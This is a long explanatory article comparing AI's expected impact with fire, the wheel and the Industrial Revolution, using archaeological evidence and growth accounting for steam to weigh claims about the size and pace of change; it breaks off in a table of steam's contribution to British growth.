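# Comparing AI with Fire, the Wheel and the Industrial Revolution: What Each Analogy Implies for the Pace of Change

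## What people claim when they compare AI with fire, the wheel or the Industrial Revolution

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with fire, the wheel or the Industrial Revolution to say how much they think it will change human life. Heads of technology companies make these comparisons in interviews and AI researchers in essays, and a large group of economists publicly endorsed one in July 2026. The Industrial Revolution was the move to mechanised production that began in Britain and lasted from about 1760 to 1860. People began using the wheel thousands of years earlier, and fire long before that.

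People who compare AI with fire, the wheel or the Industrial Revolution may be making a claim about how large the change will be, how fast it will come, what mechanism will bring it about, or who will gain and who will lose. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. A technology could change as much as steam did but take two centuries to do so, or it could spread in five years and leave wages unchanged. Most well-known comparisons make only one or two of these claims, and the same speaker often makes different ones in different years.

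### The main statements, 2016 to 2026

The most careful of these comparisons is also the earliest still in wide circulation. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which explains the priorities of a large American grant-maker, uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky saw two main routes to it. AI might outperform people across a wide array of jobs and so remake the economy directly, or it might contribute so much to science and engineering that another world-changing technology arrived early.

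Because that definition leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- They could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
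- A technology built around AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could be the main driver.

The condition about jobs concerns what AI can do, whereas the short definition concerns the effect it has had on the world. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one too, but conceded that neither strictly implies the other. Much of the dispute over pace is about how long the effect would take to follow the capability, since employers could leave a capable system unused for years. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more. He based this largely on undocumented conversations and admitted that he could not hope to be very convincing.

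The fire comparison comes from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. At a town hall hosted by the broadcaster MSNBC and the technology site Recode on 19 January 2018, he described AI as "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire", as Morris (2018) reported in *Google CEO Has No Regrets About Firing Author of Anti-Diversity Memo*. He added that fire kills people too, and that humanity had to overcome its downsides to get the benefit, according to Prakash (2023) in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*. He repeated the comparison in Davos five days later, according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018), and on American television in April 2023. Each time, he used fire to convey AI's importance and warn of its dangers, but he gave no date or rate of change.

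In June 2025, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sundar Pichai whether historians a thousand years from now might rank AI first among all inventions for raising productivity. Pichai stood by his earlier claim. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he also wonders whether recency bias affects such rankings, recalling that when he thought about an operation he had undergone two years before, he had felt that anaesthesia must be the greatest invention. He ranked AI higher because it can improve itself and speeds up the making of other things, a combination he thought no earlier technology had offered. Burleigh (2025) quotes Pichai in December 2025 calling AI the most profound technology and adding that people would have to work through "societal disruption", with every job open to change, including his own.

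The comparison with the wheel comes from Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a pioneer of the neural networks behind present-day AI. In a March 2023 interview with CBS News, he called AI "comparable in scale with the Industrial Revolution or electricity — or maybe the wheel". The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton, alumnus Nick Frosst discuss impact and potential of new AI* opens with this quotation. Hinton's claim is only about scale. The list would be useless as a guide to pace anyway, because its examples range from prehistory to the age of electricity.

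Two and a half years later, in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, Hinton (2025) dropped the comparison with the wheel and added a claim about speed. He writes that AI is now "perhaps, comparable to the Industrial Revolution", but on a much faster timescale. His reason to expect further progress is that neural networks work better when they are bigger and have more data, and investors are paying for both. He also writes that AI will probably replace most jobs that consist of mundane intellectual work, and that inequality will grow. The short essay makes all four claims but gives no figures for any of them.

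Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, does give figures. He was its chief executive when he made the statements below, and in August 2026 he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026). At first he too compared only size. At a London conference in 2024, he said that AI with a general human level of intelligence would be "at least as big as the Industrial Revolution", and possibly more like electricity or fire, according to The Press and Journal. By August 2025 he was telling *The Guardian* that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (quoted in Crouse, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, 2025).

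By the spring of 2026, Hassabis had dropped the "maybe" and was describing a change "unfolding over a decade instead of a century", as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. In a conversation at Stanford University, published that June by McDowell (2026), he multiplied the size of the change by its speed to get a hundredfold figure, which he called probably an underestimate. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, is more "akin to the discovery of electricity or fire" than to the internet or the mobile phone. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes this comparison alongside the tenfold figures. Hassabis uses fire in the essay to convey how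 momentous AGI would be, but his claim about speed rests entirely on the comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

His decade is separate from his forecast of when AGI will arrive. At Stanford he expected AGI in about 2030, give or take a year. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that he later narrowed the forecast to within two to three years. If the decade begins when AGI arrives, most of a change ten times the size of the Industrial Revolution should be over by about 2040. This is a bold claim that most people now alive could live to check, unlike a comparison with fire.

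Hassabis is more guarded about the mechanism. In May 2026 he described the position as "soft self-improvement", meaning that AI coding agents were making engineers much more productive, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He told his Stanford audience that it would be wrong for a few companies or nations to take the benefits. He also said that nobody yet had a concrete answer for how everyone would share them.

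Hassabis complained at Stanford that the economists he met were sceptical and kept asking where AI was in the output figures. Less than a month after that conversation appeared, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a short public statement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) summarises it as a warning that AI could drive an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and on a vastly shorter timeline. One of the organisers, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have a "few years" to adapt to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories list large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. The statement is worded with "may" and "could", so its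 signatories are committed to preparing for such a change but not to any particular estimate of how likely it is.

Many of the people quoted here have a stake in AI. Pichai and Hassabis lead companies that sell it, Korinek was on leave at the AI company Anthropic when he spoke, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signatories. Hassabis acknowledged that the public may be detecting ulterior motives, such as raising money, behind some of what AI leaders say. These interests don't make the comparisons wrong, but they are a reason to ask what would have to be true of the world for the comparisons to be right.

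### How large a change the Industrial Revolution was

Luke Muehlhauser thinks that most people who read Karnofsky's definition underestimate how large a change it describes. In a note for Open Philanthropy, for which Karnofsky was also writing, he partly blamed the phrase "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to something much smaller. People who count electrification as the second revolution and computing as the third may well take "comparable to the industrial revolution" to mean "comparable to computers".

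Muehlhauser charted six measures of well-being and power from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE, including gross domestic product (GDP) per head, which is the value of everything an economy produces divided by its population. He sets out the figures and their weaknesses in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*

| Measure | Before about 1800 | Afterwards | Weakness of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, world | 25 to 30 years | A peak about 36 years higher by 2000 | The early line is a smooth approximation of historians' views |
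| GDP per head, world, in 1990 dollars | About 90 to 200 | 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900, 6,539 in 2000 | All figures come from one economist, Bradford DeLong |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | A long fall | Estimates begin only in 1820 |
| Energy captured per person per day | A very slow rise | A steep rise | Estimates cover only the leading regions of West and East |
| War-making capacity, a stand-in for technological power | Differences too small to see on the chart | A steep rise | The score is relative and covers the same leading regions |
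| Share of people living in a democracy | Near zero, 0.69 per cent in 1800 | A steep rise | The dataset starts in 1800, so he sets earlier years to zero |

All six lines bend sharply within a few decades of 1800, and nothing else in recorded history changed them nearly as much. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed almost a tenth of the world's people, but it had no lasting effect on the measures. Even a universal cure for cancer would have a much smaller effect than industrialisation, adding only 2.83 years to American life expectancy, compared with the 36 years the world gained after industrialisation.

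Muehlhauser acknowledges that he found no long-run data on happiness or social ties. He assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the bends in the charts, but says this is "quite plausibly wrong". The charts also plot averages over the world or its leading regions, so they show the size of the change but not who gained or lost. An average can rise while particular workers lose out for decades.

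Hassabis's claim that AI will be "ten times bigger" than the Industrial Revolution is hard to take literally for poverty, democracy or life expectancy. The share of people in extreme poverty cannot fall below zero, and the share living in democracies cannot exceed 100 per cent. Ten times the gain in life expectancy would be about 360 years. If he means the phrase literally, he must be referring to output, energy or technological power, and he has not said which.

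The Industrial Revolution, the usual benchmark for rapid change, was slow to appear in world averages. Historians usually place the British Industrial Revolution between about 1760 and 1830, Muehlhauser notes, while the bends in the charts of world figures fall roughly between 1800 and 1880. The large differences took many more decades to build up.

For this reason Muehlhauser separates the moment when an effect becomes settled from the moment when people feel it. He suggests that the eventual impact of industrialisation may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of it still lay ahead. When he and his colleagues spoke of AI having such an impact within a few decades, they meant that developments in that period might "lock in" the outcome, not that living standards would have changed by then. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test. An observer in 1810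 with perfect statistics on world GDP per head would have seen a figure of around 200 dollars, hardly outside the range of earlier centuries. Normal economic data are therefore consistent with both a correct forecast of lock-in and a wrong one.

### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, begin with Pichai's line about fire and electricity and later ask what it could mean. They start with practically irreversible change, which no group could undo, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Electricity is an example, because society depends on it so heavily that removing it would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. They then sort such changes into three levels by breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how much they change).

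*Narrowly transformative* AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. *Transformative* AI, in their usage, would change most important aspects of life and raise productivity across the economy, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. *Radically transformative* AI would go further and shift the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the radically transformative level, so the labels are easy to confuse.

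Several of the famous comparisons are loose by this scale. Electricity is a full level below the Industrial Revolution, but Hinton's "Industrial Revolution or electricity" spans both levels, and in 2024 Hassabis ranked electricity above the Industrial Revolution. Speakers who mix these comparisons probably mean little more than that AI is very important.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear case of a single technology bringing about radical change alone. Clusters of technologies, combined with other social factors, seem to have done so. AI might still bring about such change, they argue, because it is less a single invention than a method that yields many, from language processing to robotics. They think AI could reach electricity's level of impact much sooner than electricity did, since it runs on information technology that is already in place. That speed could also hurt workers,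 because entrepreneurs would have less time to find new uses for the labour that machines free up.

### Measuring size, speed and pay

Economists use the term *general-purpose technology* for a technology that starts with much room for improvement and comes to be widely used, in many ways, with many spillovers into other activities. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take this definition from Richard Lipsey and his co-authors, and give the steam engine, electricity and computers as examples. Calling AI a general-purpose technology is a claim about the breadth of its uses and effects, and does not imply a change in long-run trends like the one after 1800.

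*Total factor productivity* measures technical progress indirectly. If an economy's output grows by 3 per cent in a year, and extra workers and machinery account for 2 percentage points of that, the remaining percentage point is growth in total factor productivity, meaning that the economy got more out of the same inputs. Better technology is one cause of this growth, but the remainder also includes anything else that the count of labour and capital misses.

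*Doubling time* is the number of years a quantity takes to double, which is roughly 70 divided by its annual growth rate in per cent. At 2 per cent a year, that is about 35 years. On DeLong's figures, world GDP per head took a little over forty years to double in the second half of the nineteenth century and about thirty in the twentieth. People who claim that AI will make growth much faster are claiming that this doubling time will become much shorter.

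The *real wage* is pay adjusted for the prices workers face. If a weaver's pay and the cost of food and rent both rise by a tenth, the real wage stays the same. Output per head can rise for years while real wages stay flat if the gains go to the owners of machines or land, so we can't tell from growth figures who benefits.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Long-run data on output and well-being can test claims about the size of a change, but mostly after the event. Evidence on speed comes from archaeological finds, productivity records for steam and electricity, and figures on how quickly people take up AI. On mechanism, growth models show what would follow if AI sped up invention, and studies of AI in research test whether it is doing so. Wage records, histories of single trades and current employment data show who gained and who lost. Forecasts cover all four kinds of claim, but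 they are only as good as the evidence and assumptions behind them.

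## Archaeological evidence: how fire and the wheel came into use

Neither Pichai's comparison with fire nor Hinton's with the wheel included a date or a rate of change, but archaeologists have rough dates for both technologies. Early humans such as *Homo erectus* were probably using fire a million years ago, but clear signs of regular use begin only about 400,000 years ago. The earliest traces of wheeled transport date from the fourth millennium BCE, and within a few centuries people were hitching carts to animals.

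### Using, keeping and making fire

The discovery of fire involved at least three separate skills: taking burning wood from a wildfire, keeping a fire alive, and lighting a new one. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) describes early humans acquiring these skills in that order over a million years.

These skills differ greatly in practice. Lightning starts most wildfires, and outside the tropics they are seasonal and hard to predict, so a group that could only collect fire might go without it for months. A group that kept its fire going had to spend time gathering fuel instead of hunting or foraging. A group that could strike sparks needed only tinder and fuel.

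The anthropologist John Hawks thinks archaeologists make too much of the ability to make fire. In *Sparking ancient fires*, he points out that people who depend on fire mostly build new fires from the coals of old ones, and strike a light only when that fails. Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, think the earliest fire users could only bring home fire they found in the landscape and tend it until it went out. As evidence of regular use, MacDonald, Scherjon and colleagues (2021), in *Middle Pleistocene fire use*, look for several kinds of burnt material at many sites, recurring over time.

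| Skill | Site | Date (years ago) | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using | Koobi Fora and Chesowanja, Kenya | 1.6 to 1.4 million | Reddened or baked earth near stone tools | Davis and colleagues |
| Using | Wonderwerk Cave, South Africa, older layer | Between 1.79 and 1.07 million | Burnt bones of small mammals | Marin-Monfort and colleagues |
| Using | Wonderwerk Cave, younger layer | About 1 million | Wood ash, burnt bone and heated stone together | Marin-Monfort and colleagues |
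| Keeping | Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, Israel | About 790,000 | Repeated fires, with charred food plants and fish | Hawks |
| Keeping, as a regular habit | Many sites in Europe, the Levant and Africa | From about 400,000 | Hearths, charcoal, burnt bone and heated stone | MacDonald and colleagues |
| Making | Barnham, England | More than 400,000 | A hearth, heat-shattered handaxes and two pieces of iron pyrite | Davis and colleagues |
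| Making | Several sites in France | About 50,000 | Handaxes with wear like that from striking pyrite | Davis and colleagues |

The evidence for fire use is least certain at the oldest sites. At Chesowanja, the burnt material consists of a few large lumps of baked clay, and *The discovery of fire by humans* acknowledges that they could have come from a natural fire nearby.

On these dates, the first good evidence of using fire is roughly 600,000 years older than the first evidence of making it. The true gap may be shorter. Pyrite, the mineral that early people struck against flint for sparks, breaks down in humid air, so many old fire-making kits have probably disintegrated, according to *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*. Hawks points out that the "first" evidence of a behaviour often reflects what archaeologists can detect more than when the behaviour began.

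### Telling a hearth from a wildfire

A wildfire can redden soil and crack flint just as a campfire can. Ash and charcoal would help to identify a hearth, but wind and rain carry them off. At Barnham, a disused clay pit in Suffolk, Davis and colleagues found no ash and very little charcoal. What they had was a patch of reddened silt about 55 centimetres by 30, with heat-damaged flint tools around it. They tested the patch in four ways:

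- **Microscopy.** Thin slices of the silt owed their colour to haematite, a mineral that forms when iron-rich sediment is heated. It was spread evenly, which suggests that it formed on the spot. Samples from just beside the patch showed no heating.
- **Magnetism.** Heat also creates magnetic minerals. The team baked unheated silt from the site in a laboratory, and the closest match to the patch came after at least twelve heatings of four hours each. Fires that return to one small spot are more typical of people than of nature.
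- **Chemistry.** Burning wood releases compounds called polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons. The light ones can drift a long way, while the heavy ones tend to settle near the fire. Heavy ones dominated in the patch, whereas the sediment around it held the background record of regional wildfires.
- **Infrared absorption.** Clay absorbs infrared light differently once it has been heated. Some samples had reached more than 750 °C.

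The magnetic test is inexact because the ancient samples were much less magnetic than the laboratory ones. The team attributes this to later mixing with unheated clay, and so does not estimate the number of fires. Together, though, the tests are strong evidence that people tended a fire at Barnham.

The team's case that people lit the fire in the hearth relies on two small fragments of pyrite, which have turned into other iron minerals but are still recognisable by their crystal structure. Geologists have examined more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region without finding any pyrite, so someone probably carried these pieces in. One came from the ancient soil, beside heated flint but about 45 metres from the hearth. The other lay on the surface of that soil and may have moved.

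Other specialists disagree about how much two fragments can prove. Scientific American's *Ancient humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than scientists realized* notes that the excavators found none of the scars that striking leaves on flint and pyrite. In Metcalfe's *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (2025), Wil Roebroeks of Leiden University praised the analysis but said the team seemed to be "stretching the evidence". Dennis Sandgathe of Simon Fraser University, who is usually sceptical of such claims, found this one compelling, though he thinks fire-making was extremely rare at the time. They disagree about whether people there made fire and how often, but neither disputes that the site belongs in the record of early fire.

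Wildfires don't burn inside deep caves, so they are easier to rule out there. At Wonderwerk, Marin-Monfort and colleagues shone blue light on small fossil bones and viewed them through a filter that makes burnt bone glow red. All 32 white and grey bones tested from the older layer had been burnt, and infrared tests gave the same result. Barn owls, whose pellets covered the floor, had eaten most of the small animals in the cave, so the bones are poor evidence of what people ate, though they are good evidence of fire.

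Wonderwerk also shows how isolated the early evidence of fire is. Five years before these results, MacDonald and colleagues pointed out that archaeologists had recovered millions of stone tools of roughly the same age from the other side of the same hills, and that none had been heated. People may have had fire in the cave but not a short distance away.

### Whether cooking changed the human body

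The best argument that fire had a profound effect is that it altered human biology. Richard Wrangham, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that cooking releases more calories from food and reduces the energy needed to digest it. He thinks this extra energy allowed humans to support large brains, as Harvard Magazine's *How cooking made us human* explains. Modern humans seem unable to survive on raw wild food, so the body must have come to depend on cooking at some point. Wrangham and his colleague Rachel Carmody have used changes in anatomy to date the first use of fire to *Homo erectus*, about 1.8 million years ago.

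Roebroeks and Paola Villa, of the University of Colorado, raised the main archaeological objection in *On the earliest evidence for habitual use of fire in Europe* (2011). They compiled a database of 141 possible fireplace sites in Europe, dating from 1.2 million to 35,000 years ago, and rated their confidence in each. *Neanderthals nifty at controlling fire, study shows*, by Scott, explains that they counted a site as solid evidence if it had two or more kinds of trace, such as charcoal and burnt bone. Fire became a significant part of life in Europe only from about 400,000 to 300,000 years ago. People were living at Happisburgh in England some 800,000 years ago and left no sign of fire, although most archaeologists had assumed that nobody could have settled the cold north without it.

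Roebroeks and Villa allow that some people may have used fire earlier. As Hawks explains in *Did humans colonize the northern latitudes without fire?*, they deny only that this earlier use was habitual. But the cooking hypothesis requires habitual use, because jaws and guts would not have adapted to cooked meals eaten only once or twice a year.

The absence of hearths is weak evidence against early fire use if hearths rarely survive. Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, detected burning at an Israeli site that had no visible trace of it, so other early fires may have escaped notice. The scarcity of early evidence in Europe is harder to explain this way because the record there includes deep, layered cave deposits at Atapuerca in Spain and Arago in France. MacDonald and colleagues note that the only traces of fire from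 the earlier period in those layers are a few scattered specks of charcoal.

Wrangham (2017), in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic*, accepts that evidence of controlled fire is scarce before 400,000 years ago, but argues that a late date is also hard to reconcile with human anatomy. Early *Homo* already had weak jaws and small teeth, which are hard to explain on a raw diet, and the physical changes around 400,000 years ago seem too small for a switch to cooked food. He concludes that no solution is yet satisfactory.

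The two sides differ by about 1.4 million years on when people came to depend on fire. If Wrangham's date is right, the effects on the body had more than a million years to build up. If the later date is right, people lived alongside fire for hundreds of thousands of years before it mattered much to them. Davis and colleagues link fire-making to a broader shift in behaviour, accompanied by steady growth in brain size, but even that shift took about 200,000 years, from about 500,000 to 300,000 years ago. If fire is the right comparison for AI, it implies that human bodies and social life would change too slowly for any government to plan for, because nobody who saw the change begin would live to see any result.

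### How fire use spread, and how some groups lost it

MacDonald and colleagues think that regular fire use spread quickly. Signs of it appear between 400,000 and 350,000 years ago in Africa, the Levant and western Europe, among populations that had separated long before. If each population had invented the habit in response to its surroundings, fire use should have tracked the climate, but early sites with good evidence come from both warm and cold periods. Inherited behaviour would have taken many generations to spread across so many populations. Migration is faster, and learning from neighbours is fastest, since a skill can travel great distances in a few years.

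They favour learning, and infer that groups met often enough, and on good enough terms, to copy each other. They also concede that the dates are too imprecise to separate learning from migration by speed alone. "Quickly" here means within 50,000 years, 500 times as long as the Industrial Revolution. The evidence would look much the same whether the skill crossed the continents in a century or in 40,000 years.

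According to Scientific American, other archaeologists think people of this period lived in bands of perhaps a dozen that rarely met. Sandgathe argues that such groups would have discovered and forgotten fire-making many times. If the skill had been common, he says, someone would have found pyrite at another of the dozens of excavated sites of this age. But pyrite decays, so its absence elsewhere is weaker evidence than he suggests.

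There is better evidence that people can lose the skill of making fire. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 93 hunter-gatherer groups, several of which could not make fire when ethnographers studied them. The Sirionó of South America said they had once known how. When all their fires went out, they raided nearby settlements for a flame. There are hints of something similar among the Neanderthals. At seven of their sites, the share of burnt stone tools was lower in layers from cold periods, when fire would have been most useful but lightning was rarer.

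Arinyo i Prats and colleagues built a model to see whether a Neanderthal group could have forgotten how to turn a wildfire into a campfire. In the model, the number of people with the skill shrinks exponentially while nobody uses it. Each use restores the full number, but the skill is lost if the number falls below one before the next wildfire. If half the experts forget each year, the skill lasts about 3.3 years with ten experts and 4.3 with twenty, so doubling the number adds only one year. A single long gap between wildfires has a far greater effect. In the full model, too, irregular gaps were by far the strongest cause of loss, and the number of experts was the weakest. For most plausible settings, the skill was more likely to be lost than retained.

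The model assumes that the group is isolated and can't borrow embers from anyone, and it shows only that forgetting was possible. Hawks dismisses the idea that early humans depended on lightning for hundreds of thousands of years as "poppycock". But the modern cases show, independently of the model, that a people can lose even a skill as useful as lighting a fire.

### The first wheels

People used rotating tools long before they had carts. *12,000-year-old spindle whorls and the innovation of wheeled rotational technologies* treats the whorl, a pierced weight that keeps a spindle turning while someone spins thread, as a forerunner of the wheel and axle. It also cites the archaeologist Gordon Childe's view that the main innovations of the Industrial Revolution extended earlier rotary devices. If Childe was right, the wheel and the Industrial Revolution belong partly to the same line of development,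 so they are not independent precedents for AI.

The earliest known depictions of wheeled transport are clay models of four-wheeled wagons from the Carpathian region of eastern Europe. Archaeologists have found more than 150 of them, and most or all are drinking mugs with a handle at one end. The Boleráz culture, which made them, had formed by 3600 BCE. The oldest surviving transport wheel comes from the Ljubljana Marshes in Slovenia and is between 5,100 and 5,350 years old.

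Scholars disagree about where the wheel was invented. Early finds from Europe and the Near East are too close in age for carbon dating to identify a single inventor. Some scholars conclude that the wheel developed gradually over a wide area rather than in one place. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* (Alacoque, Bulliet and James, 2024) argues instead that copper miners in the Carpathians invented it, perhaps as early as 3900 BCE.

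In their account, the miners started with loose rollers under a load. Rollers reduce friction, but each one drops out at the back and someone has to carry it to the front, which is awkward in a narrow tunnel. Sockets under the container would have kept the rollers in place. The rollers then rubbed against the sockets, but the miners could smooth and grease those surfaces. Grooves in the rollers would have held the grease. Over time the grooves merged into one wide channel, leaving a thin axle with a wheel at each end.

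A thin axle makes the cart much easier to push. If *k* is the radius of the axle divided by that of the wheel, *μ* the coefficient of friction between axle and socket, *m* the mass of the cart and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, then the force needed is

P = *m* *g* *μ* *k* / √(1 + *μ*²(1 − *k*²)).

With a friction coefficient of 0.3, pushing a 100-kilogram cart on plain rollers takes a force equal to the weight of 30 kilograms. With an axle one-tenth as wide as the wheel, it takes less than the weight of 3 kilograms. Each small thinning of the axle reduces the force a little, so miners could have reached the wheel by steady improvement without imagining the finished design.

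Alacoque and colleagues then gave a computer program a solid roller and had it search for shapes that were both stiff and easy to push. Grooves appeared, deepened and merged, and after 776 rounds the roller had become an axle with two wheels. The researchers had searched for a starting shape and a goal that would lead to this result, so it is less surprising than it looks. The simulation shows that a gradual path from roller to wheel exists, but not that anyone took it, and there is no direct evidence of rollers in the Carpathians.

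The mugs partly fit the mining story. They have no yokes or harness, and Live Science's *1st wheel was invented 6,000 years ago in the Carpathian Mountains* reports that their sides slope like those of modern mining cars. These details suggest mine carts, but a potter may simply have left out the oxen. The single-origin theory is plausible but unproven.

### What carts needed before they were useful

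On the first wheelsets, both wheels were fixed to the axle and turned together. In a corner, the outer wheel has further to go than the inner one, so one of them drags. A four-wheeled cart with two such axles was even worse at turning. This mattered little in a mine, where people could dig a straight and level passage. Kai James, who co-wrote the study, told Georgia Tech (2024) that rollers also work only on flat, firm ground along a straight path.

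Outside the mine, the wheel needed animals, smoothed ground and people skilled at building carts. Economists would call these complementary investments, meaning the other things a technology requires before it becomes useful. The slightly later carts from around the Carpathians were larger, had a single axle so that they could turn, and were pulled by animals. Wheels that spin independently of the axle, which turn more easily and put less strain on the wood, came some 500 years after the first wheelsets. The idea of the wheel may have reached new places within a few generations, but its usefulness depended on what people there already had.

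Ancient Mexico is the best-known example of people understanding the wheel but apparently not using it for transport. Craftsmen in what is now the south of the country made small wheeled figurines, including a dog, but archaeologists have found no carts there from before Europeans arrived. The usual explanation is that the region had no domesticated animals strong enough to pull them.

If people pushed the first carts by hand, as in the Carpathian theory, a lack of draught animals can't be the whole reason. Rough or steep ground may have mattered as much, or perhaps nobody needed to move heavy loads along short, level paths. The Mexican case shows that people can know about a technology without having a use for it, so counting the figurines as adoption would give a badly wrong picture of how goods moved.

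Societies can also give up a technology after using it widely, as happened with wheeled transport in the Middle East. Richard Bulliet, the historian who co-wrote the mining study, had studied Arabic for seven years when he realised he didn't know the word for "wheel". He also couldn't remember seeing the words for wagon, cart or axle in medieval texts, according to Columbia News' *Professor’s Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*. European languages of the time had such words. His explanation is that camels had replaced carts. A camel needs no vehicle or built road, and where camels were plentiful they could be the cheaper way to move goods.

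Missing words are indirect evidence, since scholars and poets may not have bothered to write about carts. But if Bulliet is right, people in the region had the wheel, the animals and centuries of practice, and still stopped using wheels for transport when something cheaper came along. The analogy with the wheel therefore doesn't support the idea that AI must keep spreading once it has arrived. Instead, it is a reason to look at what each use of AI costs, what else it requires, and what the alternatives are.

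### Why prehistoric rates are a poor guide to AI

*Burn Selection*, a paper on fire and human evolution, plots fire-related innovations on a logarithmic timeline because recent millennia contain more of them than the millions of years before. Some of that acceleration is surely real, but some of it reflects survival, since recent objects have had less time to rot, rust or wash away. A curve drawn through the dates of surviving objects and extended to the present will therefore tend to steepen even if people invented things at a constant rate.

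Uneven survival also distorts the archaeological record at any one date. The Carpathian wagons are known from mugs because fired clay lasts and wooden carts seldom do. A culture that built carts but never made models of them could easily be missing from the record, which could make the wheel look younger than it was or its spread look faster.

The dates for early fire and the wheel are in any case too coarse to support or contradict Hassabis's expectation that the change from AI will take a decade. The older burnt layer at Wonderwerk could fall anywhere within a span of 720,000 years. Even the Ljubljana wheel, which is far more recent, has a margin of 250 years, nearly as long as the time since the Industrial Revolution began. No archaeological method could distinguish a decade from a century this far back.

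In a band of a dozen early humans, one bad winter could kill everyone who knew how to keep a fire, and the survivors had no written instructions to relearn it from. Engineers today can copy a computer program exactly and publish instructions that millions of people can read the same day. So although isolation and forgetting may explain much of fire's slow and interrupted history, they are weak reasons to expect AI to spread slowly.

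The need for complementary investments is more likely to apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on population size or literacy. Just as a cart was little use without firm ground, an AI system may be little use to a company that has not reorganised its work around it. The history of the wheel is no guide to how long such changes take in a modern economy.

Neither fire nor the wheel provides evidence about job loss. The people who first used them had no labour market in the modern sense and left no records of pay or employment. The closest evidence in the fire record is of fuel gathering, which was a new task. Camels may well have put cart builders and drivers out of work in the Middle East, but a gap in the Arabic vocabulary does not show how many there were, how quickly their trade shrank, or what they did next.

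## Growth accounts: how long steam and electricity took to raise productivity

Economists have far better records for steam, electricity and computers than archaeologists have for fire and the wheel. They can use figures on horsepower, coal use and national income to estimate how much each technology added to growth in a given period. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam made its largest contribution to British productivity growth only after 1850. Electricity had its main effect on American industry about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened, and computers took less time than either to raise productivity.

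### How growth accounting works

Growth accounting divides the growth of an economy's output into parts due to capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), labour and, as the remainder, total factor productivity. The standard equation is

Δ*Y*/*Y* = *α* Δ*K*/*K* + (1 − *α*) Δ*L*/*L* + Δ*A*/*A*

where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour and *A* total factor productivity. Each fraction is a yearly growth rate, and *α* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Using income shares as weights assumes competitive markets, in which firms pay for each input roughly what it adds to output.

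The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives figures for Britain with *α* set at 0.4. Between 1780 and 1831, capital grew by 1.5 per cent a year and contributed 0.6 percentage points to output growth. Labour grew by about 1.3 per cent a year and contributed 0.8 points. Output grew by 1.7 per cent a year, which leaves 0.3 per cent a year for total factor productivity. At that rate, output from the same inputs would have taken more than 230 years to double.

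Earlier estimates showed total factor productivity surging by 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. Economic historians have since revised this down, and the later figures show a modest acceleration followed by a long period of steady growth. The revised rate reached 0.75 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873.

Crafts estimates steam's contribution to labour productivity, or output per worker, by adding two effects. First, each worker had more steam power to use, which he measures by multiplying the growth of horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income. Second, steam power became cheaper, which freed resources for other uses. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in 1900 prices. On the 9.7 million horsepower in use by 1910, the saving was 1.84 per cent of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points a year over the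 forty years.

### What steam added to British growth

Crafts did separate calculations for railways and for stationary engines, which drove pumps and factory machinery.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
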